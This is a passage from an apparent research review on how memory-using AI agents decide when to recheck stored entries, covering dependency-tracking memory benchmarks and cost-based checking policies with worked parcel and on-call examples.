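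Suppose the copying log in the on-call test records each batch of orders when the main database sends it, not when the backup stores it. The backup's disk filled up on 3 March, so it has saved nothing since. The incident note correctly warns against switching to the backup, but the log still shows uninterrupted copying. An agent that checks the log will reject the note, switch to the backup and lose the orders sent since 3 March. Running the query again would return the same entries and make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

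The agent needs evidence that reaches it another way. It could query the backup for its most recent order and compare that with the main database's records, or place a test order and see whether it arrives. A similar test would have exposed the faulty code tool in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that used it to run 2 + 2 would not have got 4.

How much a second source adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. If two sources each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1 ÷ 82). If the second source copies the first, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time. An agent that sees two matching records cannot tell which case applies unless it knows how each record was produced.

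An independent source matters most when somebody has deliberately planted a false entry, since the same person may control several records that appear unrelated. An agent without one can still report accurately what it found. If it has checked a backup only against a log of what was sent, it can write "The log shows no interruption in sending." That is true even if the backup is empty, and an engineer who reads it can see what remains to be checked. "The backup is complete" goes beyond the evidence, and if the agent saves that sentence to memory, the next agent will not know that it rests only on the log.

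## Accurate records whose support has failed

An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion even if every memory entry was accurate when written and still matches its source record. Wang and colleagues study this problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, the source of the earlier example about a revoked signing key. Their benchmark, FALLOUT, simulates long series of conversations in which a user asks an assistant to verify and publish things that depend on one another, such as software components, research datasets or manufactured parts.

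In that example, the user pastes a list of software components in session 1, and the assistant verifies a library (grouse v2), the model it uses (aspen v3) and the model's signing key (onyx v4). In session 23 the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and in session 29 the user asks the assistant to publish the library. Memory contains the entry "Library grouse v2 passed verification", so the assistant publishes the library without checking it, along with two other objects whose support has failed. Following the entry's provenance link would not have prevented this, because the record of session 1 shows that grouse v2 did pass.

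### One failure, several wrong entries

In FALLOUT, an object passes only if it has no fault of its own and everything it rests on passes. For the library, this means:

pass(grouse) = sound(grouse) and sound(aspen) and sound(onyx)

All three conditions held in session 1, but the third stopped holding when the key was revoked. The model, one step from the failure, and the library, two steps from it, now fail too. For both, the failure is *upstream*, meaning it is in something they depend on.

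A memory system that looks for contradictions will probably miss this, because "onyx v4 is revoked" and "grouse v2 passed" have no name in common. *STALE* contains similar cases, such as a broken leg that makes a note about cycling out of date. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that looks for such dependencies when an agent returns to a shared task. With Qwen3.5-122B, the filter raised accuracy on those cases from 30.0% to 52.3%. It gave no consistent benefit on a benchmark that stated the replacements outright.

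### Why the retrieved entries are not enough

If the search in session 29 returns the pass for grouse v2 and nothing about onyx v4, the agent has the same prompt whether the store records a revocation or the key is still valid, as with paired worlds. It therefore has to check to avoid both a bad publication and a needless refusal. A model that reasons better would still have to check, because the prompt doesn't include whether the key has been revoked.

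Wang and colleagues tested how often this happens in 60 simulated histories with 2,903 publishing decisions. The agent, running on gpt-6-luna, was told to reuse what memory established and check only the rest. With a plain store of facts, it made 0.28 checks per object before any failure and published nothing that should have been held back. After a failure, it published 55% of the objects one step downstream, 61% of those two steps downstream and 71% of those further downstream. In total, it published 844 of the 1,364 objects with an upstream failure (62%).

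Limited retrieval explains most of these errors, but not all. When the agent decided without a check on objects with an outdated pass, the prompt contained no retrieved entry about the failed object in 657 cases, and the agent published 645 of them. In another 318 cases, the prompt did contain an entry about the failure, and the agent still published 199. Enlarging the prompt helped only partly. When the agent and the model that wrote its memory could both see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of the objects with an upstream failure.

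Other experiments confirm that models have trouble tracing the consequences of a failure through a long text. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used long case files in which a piece of evidence is later invalidated, and tested whether models could identify which conclusions still held. The best system that read the files answered 18.2% of the questions correctly. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, received the dependencies as structured data instead, the better of the two scored 81.8%. Some of that gain came from replacing a long narrative with a tidy format.

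Smaller models may keep planned actions whose conditions have failed, even when they are told which conditions each action requires. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three small, older open models a list of planned actions and the conditions each one required. When a condition failed, the models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have.

### Recording what a result rests on

Wang and colleagues' solution, Tether, stores each result's dependencies in memory instead of relying on the agent to trace these consequences. The dependencies are usually visible when the assistant verifies something, even if they are out of view when the failure is announced. In session 1, the list of components is in the same conversation as the verification results, so the model that writes the memory adds a field to each stored result listing the exact versions it depends on.

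When the agent later retrieves a pass, ordinary software follows these links through the whole store, including entries that the search did not return. If anything along the chain has failed, the software presents the pass to the agent as "not established". The agent does not see the links, but it can see from this label that memory does not answer the question, so it checks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its reasons failed. Their system marks affected entries as needing verification but keeps the text, because an outdated entry may still correctly answer a question about the past. The benchmark supplies the dependencies, so the system does not have to discover them.

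With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects with an upstream failure (0.3%). It made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 it made when it had no memory and verified everything. The reduction came from objects whose support was intact, which needed 0.15 checks each. The agent checked almost every object whose support had failed, so the reduction would shrink if support had failed for a larger share of objects.

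Some of the remaining checks were unnecessary. Tether also withdraws a pass when anything the object depends on has a newer version, even if the older version still works. As a result, it withdrew 9.6% of the passes that were still correct, and the agent may have to check those objects again each time it needs them.

Simpler rules either required more checks or were less safe. Withdrawing every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks. Withdrawing only the passes of objects mentioned in the same fact as the failed one worked for objects one step away, but the agent still published about half of the objects further downstream. Wang and colleagues also tried showing the agent the linked entries and letting it draw its own conclusions. It made slightly fewer checks than with Tether, but published 2.6% of the objects with an upstream failure.

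The links also have to be specific. In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) generated code repositories in which an update affected about 17 of 96 program behaviours. A rule that flagged every behaviour connected to a changed file would have made the agent recheck about 88 of the 96.

### How the form of a memory affects checking

Wang and colleagues also gave the same conversations to three existing memory systems. Mem0 stores short statements, A-Mem stores whole messages as linked notes, and Graphiti stores a network of facts about how things relate. The table shows how often the agent published objects it should have held back, and how often it checked.

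| Memory | Published: object itself had failed | Published: failure upstream | Checks per object | Checks per object with intact support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (verify everything) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Plain store of facts | 1.2% | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 16.7% | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Tether | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

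A-Mem and Graphiti look much safer than Mem0, mainly because the agent checked more often when using them. The last column shows that, with these two, the agent checked objects with intact support about as often as objects whose support had failed, so it was not targeting the failures. It was already checking more than 80% of objects before any support failed.

The reason is probably what the agent read. A-Mem supplied about 39,000 characters per request, versus Tether's 2,400, and the agent seems to have treated A-Mem's notes as background rather than as settled results. The failed object appeared in the notes in over 99% of the affected cases, yet the agent published some of those objects without checking. A short statement from Mem0 that something had passed was easier to act on, and with Mem0 the agent skipped about half of the checks.

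Graphiti also had trouble recording revocations, because it stores facts mainly as relations between two things and a revocation concerns only one. Of 240 revocations, 56 produced no fact about the revoked object, and many old passes stayed in force.

To see what the agent would do without these extra checks, Wang and colleagues told it to publish anything that memory showed as passing. They used a harder version of the test, in which some dependencies came up in separate conversations. With A-Mem, the agent published 37% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

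The systems differed in their prompts as well as in the form of their memory. With Tether and the plain store, the prompt explained that a recorded pass could justify publishing, but the prompts for the other three did not. Checking also varied by model. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both wrote the memory and acted on it, the agent using Mem0 made 0.97 checks per object, almost twice as many as with gpt-6-luna. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent checked nearly every object whichever of the three systems it used, and Mem0 extracted nothing from 97% of the sessions. A memory system can look very safe because the agent ignores it, so a low error rate is weak evidence of safety unless the checking rate is also known.

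### Links that are missing

Tether's 0.3% depends on favourable conditions. The histories were simulated, and in the main test the user stated each dependency in the same message that requested the verification. In the harder version, the user sometimes stated the dependencies in a separate session. The agent using Tether then published 9.4% of the objects with an upstream failure if that session came before the verification, and 22.1% if it came after.

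Missing links account for nearly all of this increase. The agent published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. If the dependency came first, the model writing the memory had to retrieve it later to record the link. It recorded all 274 links when the relevant entry was in view and none of the 52 when it was not. If the dependency came last, the model had to amend a stored result, and it often failed to do so even with that result in view.

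Small gaps add up along a chain. If each link has an independent probability *p* of being missing, a chain of *d* links is broken with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

With 10% of links missing, a chain of three links is broken 27% of the time. The agent then receives the outdated pass, as it would from a plain store. With a plain store, the agent published 71% of objects three or more steps from a failure, so with 10% of links missing it would publish roughly 19% of the objects three steps away. When Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 10.5% of all objects with an upstream failure, most of which were fewer than three steps from the failure.

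Other systems that withdraw dependent entries have the same weakness. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, six existing memory systems left 70–94% of the affected material available to the agent. Their own method reduced this to zero, but its design guarantees that result when every dependency is recorded. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method never repairs an entry whose derivation was not recorded.

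The failure has to be recorded too. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the assistant to recheck the affected versions, the agent using Tether published none of the software that depended on those versions, while the agent using the plain store published 62%. When the user mentioned the advisory while asking for something else, the memory usually did not record which versions had failed, and with either memory the agent published about two thirds of the software that the advisory covered directly. Weaker models also missed more failures. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether reduced unsafe publication of objects with an upstream failure only from 78% to 30%.

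To catch changes that nobody announces, Hsu and colleagues store a digital fingerprint of the exact content that each verification used. The software recomputes the fingerprints after an update and withdraws any result whose underlying content has changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, this identified outdated results better than ordinary written notes did in all seven test repositories. With Claude Sonnet 5, agents with fingerprints scored perfectly, but agents without them often did too, so the comparison was inconclusive. Fingerprints would not have helped with onyx v4, because revoking a key does not change its contents.

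Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent should verify everything if the links may be incomplete and a single bad publication is unacceptable. In the harder test, the agents using A-Mem and Graphiti checked 92–96% of the objects in families with dependencies and published only 2–3% of the objects with an upstream failure.

### When a conclusion should survive

Requiring everything to pass suits a signed library, but some conclusions have more than one independent reason. Suppose the on-call agent concluded that the backup was complete because the copying log showed no interruption and because a test order arrived. If the log turns out to be unreliable, the test order still supports the conclusion.

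Models often abandon a conclusion that is still correct when the original reason for it is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models, most of them small and now old, to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models always chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When a different candidate had the highest score, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Having the models write a brief reason before answering raised this to 74.5%.

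Software can keep such conclusions if it looks for other support before withdrawing anything. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this using dependencies logged by the agent's software. But its method keeps a conclusion if any one source remains, even if that source supports only part of it. For example, it would keep a travel plan that specifies a destination and a budget when only the evidence for the destination remains. Marking the plan as unsettled, as Tether does with a library, requires an extra check but avoids having to judge how much support is left.

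That works only if there is something reliable to check. In FALLOUT, one call to the verification service always gives the current answer. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a case without such a service, in which a model had derived the stored values from a person's records. One value was a list of important contacts, based on the person's own definition of "important". After some definitions changed, a memory system that never detected the changes gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. Another system detected nearly every change and used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recalculate the values, but only 6.7% were right. A program that exactly applied the new definitions got at least 91% right.

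## How much checking is worth its cost

Each check takes time or money, and some checks guard against errors that would hardly matter. In the shipping example from the first section, whether an agent should confirm a sixty-day-old address depends on what it is sending there. In an October 2026 study, Wang and colleagues work out when an agent should act on a memory, check it first or decline to act, and they test a program that makes this choice.

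### One address, three decisions

Suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that the address is wrong. Checking the address costs $0.50 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Declining to send the parcel costs $5 in lost business. Sending it to a wrong address costs the parcel's value, *L*.

An agent that sends without checking loses 0.20 × *L* on average, and one that declines loses $5. An agent that checks first can send the parcel if the check confirms the address and decline if it doesn't. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

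| | Check confirms the address | Check contradicts the address |
|---|---|---|
| Address is right (80%) | 76% | 4% |
| Address is wrong (20%) | 1% | 19% |

This agent declines in 23% of cases and loses the parcel in 1%. Including the cost of the check, its average loss is

0.50 + 0.23 × 5 + 0.01 × *L* = 1.65 + 0.01 × *L*

Checking has an expected cost of $1.65 + 0.01 × *L*. Sending straight away has an expected cost of 0.20 × *L*, so checking is cheaper once *L* exceeds 1.65 ÷ 0.19, or about $8.70. Declining costs $5, so checking is cheaper than declining until *L* reaches $335.

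| Parcel's value | Send without checking | Check and follow the result | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.00 | $1.70 | $5.00 | Send |
| $20 | $4.00 | $1.85 | $5.00 | Check |
| $100 | $20.00 | $2.65 | $5.00 | Check |
| $300 | $60.00 | $4.65 | $5.00 | Check |
| $1,000 | $200.00 | $11.65 | $5.00 | Decline |

The agent should therefore send printed documents that cost $5 to replace, confirm the address for a $100 parcel, and decline to send a $1,000 one. The memory entry is the same in every row, so a score calculated from it alone could not produce all three decisions.

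For the most valuable parcels, the check is not worth its $0.50 cost, because the agent would decline whatever the check showed. Even after a confirmation, the address is wrong 1.3% of the time (1 ÷ 77). For a $1,000 parcel, that is an expected loss of $13, more than the $5 cost of declining.

Wang and colleagues prove that rising stakes produce this sequence whenever an agent has one imperfect check that is cheap enough. If the check in this example cost more than $3.60, it would never be worth making. A perfect check removes the upper limit, so the agent should check however valuable the parcel is, as long as the check costs less than $4. A second check can also raise the limit. If its errors are independent of the first's and the agent sends only after both confirm, it can send parcels worth up to about $5,455 before declining outright becomes better.

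### Why a check has to be able to change the decision

The *value of information*, a concept that Ronald Howard set out in 1966, is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it decides. Without a check, the best choice for the $100 parcel is to decline, which costs $5. With the check's result, the expected loss falls to $2.15, not counting the price of the check. The result is therefore worth $2.85 for this parcel, well above the check's $0.50 price, but it is worth nothing for the $1,000 parcel.

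Wang and colleagues show that, on average, a check always leaves the risk of the action the agent already plans to take unchanged. Sending the $100 parcel unchecked has an expected loss of $20. A confirmation lowers this to $1.30 and a contradiction raises it to $82.61, but the average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still $20. The agent benefits only because it can change its plan after a contradiction. A program that scored checks by how much they reduced the risk of a fixed plan would therefore never run one.

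### AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, AMV-Guard identifies the facts the action depends on and estimates the chance that each is wrong. It then calculates the value of each available check, runs the most valuable one and recalculates. When no check is worth its cost, it allows or declines the action. If a check shows that a necessary fact is wrong, AMV-Guard returns the action to the agent, which can propose another.

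Sometimes two checks together would change a decision that neither would change alone. AMV-Guard therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In development tests, this raised the share of safe actions it carried out from 17% to 100%.

The main test used ToolSandbox, the simulated phone whose software changes facts without notifying the agent. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The figures for harm and coverage exclude cases where the agent misunderstood the task from the start. A light check uses 1 unit of resources, and some reliable checks use 3.

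| Policy | Harmful action carried out | Average cost of checks | Coverage (agent eventually acts) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Always check | 23.67% | 1.98 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

Much of AMV-Guard's safety comes from not acting, which is why its coverage is only 44.17%. It declined outright in 24.00% of cases. In the other 31.83%, the agent learned that a necessary fact was wrong and finished without taking an approved action. This caution was reasonable here, because two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful and AMV-Guard still carried out all the safe ones. With fewer wrong entries, its coverage should be higher.

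The "always check" policy did harm in 23.67% of cases, but it usually proceeds once it runs out of suitable checks, regardless of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its harm rate therefore doesn't show that checking was useless or that more of it is dangerous. A fairer comparison for AMV-Guard is the policy that chose its checks in advance, which had the same probability estimates and risk limits. AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than that policy's because it could revise its choice after each result.

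Measuring only task completion would have hidden most of these differences. An agent that always proceeded completed 68.23% of tasks but did harm in 68.75% of all episodes, so at least about 37% of episodes were both completed and harmful. Even with AMV-Guard, harm occurred in 7.03% of episodes when harm from the agent's own misunderstandings was counted.

Another test varied only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked in none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8% of the medium-stakes cases and 62.8% of the high-stakes cases. It let no harmful actions through at high stakes, but let them through in 64.2% of the medium-stakes cases. A program that weighs possible losses against the effort of checking accepts some errors by design, and how many it accepts depends on the values people assign to each.

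The benefits were less clear elsewhere. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard again prevented every harmful action that the test attributed to memory, but the agent completed 70.16% of tasks, compared with 77.19% when it always proceeded. Wang and colleagues also tested the decision rule alone in AppWorld, a different set of simulated apps. The rule reduced harmful actions from 18.95% to 7.89% of cases, but the agent carried out only 70.53% of the safe actions, and task completion fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The AppWorld figures are imprecise because that test had only 100 tasks.

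### Checks that compete with work

AMV-Guard acts when an agent is about to use an entry. An agent can also maintain its memory between uses, but this takes time away from its tasks. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) study an agent that can use each step either to work or to recheck something it believes. Their program, also called ERRAND, decides which rechecks are worth a step.

Let *q* be the chance that an entry is stale. If the agent is using the entry, a check has a chance *q* of exposing the problem and preventing the loss from misuse. If the agent has set the entry aside, a check has a chance 1 − *q* of showing that it still holds, which recovers the gain the agent was forgoing. The value of the check is the smaller of the two:

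value = min(*q* × loss from misuse, (1 − *q*) × gain forgone)

For example, if the loss is 3 and the gain is 1, a check is worth 0.15 when *q* is 5%, 0.75 when *q* is 25%, and 0.10 when *q* is 90%. Checks are most valuable between the extremes, because an entry that is almost certainly current doesn't need one, and the agent can stop using an entry that is almost certainly stale. Tether's savings have a similar cause, because a check adds little when nothing a result depends on has changed.

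The parcel example follows the same formula if the check is perfect. The loss from misuse is *L* − 5, because the agent could have declined for $5. The gain forgone is the $5 the agent would have saved by sending the parcel.

ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the entry and how long the answer is likely to stay useful, then divides by the number of steps the check takes. It makes the check only if the result exceeds a minimum, which rises when the limit on checking is tight. It also updates its estimates from whatever the agent sees while working. Many checks of frequently used entries therefore happen during ordinary work, and ERRAND can use separate checks for entries that the work rarely touches.

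Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where paths close and prices change without notice. The agent started with 26 correct entries and worked for 2,000 steps. Without maintenance, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on still-correct entries, but only 6.3% of those that relied on stale ones. The table compares policies by their success on all steps where a check could have mattered.

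| Policy | Limit on checks | Steps spent on checks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | 0% | 51.1% |
| Random entries | 12 per 100 steps | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Fixed schedule | 12 per 100 steps | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Eager (most doubtful entry first) | 12 per 100 steps | 12.1% | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 12 per 100 steps | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| Eager | None | 70.7% | 67.4% |
| ERRAND | None | 11.0% | 71.4% |

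When checking was unlimited, eager checking took up 70.7% of the steps and still did worse than ERRAND, which used 11.0% of its steps for checking. When checking was limited, always checking the most doubtful entry was hardly better than choosing entries at random. How doubtful an entry is matters less than what the agent would gain by resolving the doubt.

Fixed schedules did poorly when the world changed faster than expected. In a second simulated world, one schedule was based on published estimates of how long facts last. Its success rate fell from 68.3% to 46.7% as changes became more frequent, while ERRAND's stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. A fixed expiry period for memory entries, such as Copilot's 28 days, could have the same weakness.

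The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small and now old model. With an even smaller model of 4 billion parameters, ERRAND's advantage over eager checking shrank from 10.0 percentage points to 2.1. In the main test, the advantage was only 1.8 points on steps where the agent used a stored entry, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from stopping the agent from using stale entries. Nobody has tested ERRAND on memories that an agent wrote itself, since the researchers supplied all 26 entries.

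### Probabilities and costs that an agent may not have

Both programs depend on good estimates of how likely an entry is to be wrong. Estimates are *calibrated* when they match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the entries given a 20% chance of error are wrong. If the agent in the parcel example estimated the chance at 2% when it was really 20%, it would start checking at a parcel value of about $44 instead of $8.70. It would send a $20 parcel unchecked and lose $4 on average, although checking would have cut the average loss to $1.85.

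When AMV-Guard used the confidence recorded in memory or reported by the model without calibrating it, it made no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.83% of cases. To get good results, it needed training examples with known answers from the same simulated phone. With a tenth of these examples, it let harmful actions through in 3.40% of cases, and the program carried out 86% of safe actions. In *ERRAND*, replacing the calibrated estimates with uncalibrated ones lowered success from 71.3% to 58.3%, which is no better than checking at random. Calculating the value of a check therefore doesn't help if the probabilities are poor.

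An agent's own confidence is a weak substitute for checking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of asking agents for their confidence all gave figures above the agents' actual success rates. The figures helped rank cases by certainty, but needed correction before they could be used as probabilities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence late in the tasks, which is a concern for agents that rely on memory over long periods.

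Someone also has to decide how serious each error is. The simulators score a wrong recipient or a failed task, but not a damaged reputation or harm that appears months later. AMV-Guard also requires an estimate of how reliable each check is, and it can miss a fact that the action depends on. When Wang and colleagues gave it unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar subjects or loosely worded text, harmful actions went ahead in 8–15% of cases. ERRAND did not require an estimate of how quickly the world was changing, but most of its entries contained a single fact that one visit could settle, unlike a note such as "customers dislike discounts".

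*SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a rule that depends less on costs. The agent lists the plausible states of the world and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for evidence that would rule out the dangerous ones, or does something conservative. The hard part is making the list complete, because the rule gives no protection against possibilities the agent leaves out.

### Whether models weigh the costs themselves

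AMV-Guard and ERRAND make these calculations in software outside the model, so their results do not show that a model would make the same choices unaided. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The model, Qwen3-8B, could pick a box or first look inside one, but each look reduced the prize by a known proportion. It followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it did not know the odds and 94% when the prompt stated them. The difference is partly due to missing information, since nobody can play optimally without the odds. But the 94% result shows that even a small model can do the reasoning when given the odds.

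In a more realistic task, the same model could answer a factual question from memory or take a penalty to search first. On its own, it adjusted how often it searched only weakly to the size of the penalty. When Ding and colleagues gave it calibrated estimates of whether it already knew each answer, it searched less as the penalty grew. Its average score rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

A model that is told the stakes may still not act on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions that they could answer or skip. A correct answer earned 1 point, a skipped question 0, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash and are now old, almost never skipped a question,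 even at the highest penalties. They had failed to use their own stated confidence, since the scores of all ten models on the hardest exam improved when software applied the correct rule to it. But the scores were still below zero, worse than skipping every question, because the stated confidence was also too high.

Agents that can take irreversible actions have a similar problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and decline or ask for clarification in the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel first and then find no suitable seat. Checking the seats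 would have taken little effort, but it was useful only before the cancellation.

Training can teach a model roughly when to check the original data, without assigning an explicit number to the effort of checking. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether stored summaries were enough to answer a question or the system should open the original conversation. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised opening the original unnecessarily. On LoCoMo, the system opened the original for 39.0% of questions and answered 85.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 75.5% when it used only summaries and 87.3% when it always used the originals. The 2.2-point gap between selective checking and always using the originals is small for a benchmark in which, according to the audit that Spencer cites, about 6% of the reference answers are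 seriously wrong.

The system read 54.1% less text than one that always used the originals, or about 46% less counting the text the small model read. But the small model recognised only 71.7% of the questions for which the summaries were inadequate. That may be acceptable for questions about old conversations, but it would not be for expensive parcels. The training did not account for how serious each error would be.

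### When skipping a check is a failure

An agent is justified in relying on an unchecked entry if no available check is worth its cost, given what the agent could know at the time. Otherwise, relying on the entry is uncritical acceptance. To apply this standard, a tester must first work out what the check costs, how reliable it is, and what happens if the agent is wrong.

In the on-call test, an agent that follows a false note closes the shop for an hour when it could have switched to the backup in a minute, so it loses 59 minutes. An agent that doesn't check should still follow the note, because losing orders is worse than closing the shop. Suppose a query to the copying log takes half a minute and the log is reliable. The query is then worth making if the chance that the note is false exceeds 0.5 ÷ 59, or about 0.8%. The agent doesn't know the exact chance, but it has no good reason to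 think that fewer than 1 in 100 such notes are false. The tester can therefore count skipping this check as a failure under any reasonable estimate of that chance.

A less reliable log could reverse that verdict. Suppose the log is right only 95% of the time and the agent thinks the note is as likely to be false as true. Even if the log shows uninterrupted copying, there is a 5% chance that the backup is incomplete. If losing the orders would be as bad as closing the shop for more than about 19 hours, the agent should repair the main database rather than switch, whatever the log shows. Leaving the log unopened would then not be a failure, but the agent should look for a better check, such as a test order, if one is available.

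One case's outcome should not affect the score. An agent that sends $5 documents to unconfirmed addresses will lose some of them even though it is following the best policy. An agent that declines the task without checking may have been too cautious, but it has not relied on the memory entry.

When an agent can make only a few checks, each one takes the place of another it could have made. Nakayashiki's agents could check two of six entries, so skipping the discount warning was a failure only if checking it would have been more useful than one of the checks they chose. His rule of preferring entries that prohibit an action is a rough way to make this comparison without numbers.

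A test can also measure whether agents respond to the stakes, by changing the consequences while keeping the memory entry the same. Suppose the on-call agent has to pay $20 to retrieve an archived log and estimates a 20% chance that the note is false. If closing unnecessarily for an hour would lose $10,000 in sales at the busiest time of day, checking avoids an expected loss of $2,000. If the same closure would lose $30 at night, checking avoids an expected loss of only $6. The agent should therefore pay for the log during the day and follow the note at night. If it pays in both cases, the tester should record the $20 spent at night as unnecessary checking. If it pays in neither, it has accepted the daytime note uncritically. The tester should report the checking rate separately for each level of stakes, because an overall rate of 50% could come from an agent that gets both cases right or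 from one that checks at random.
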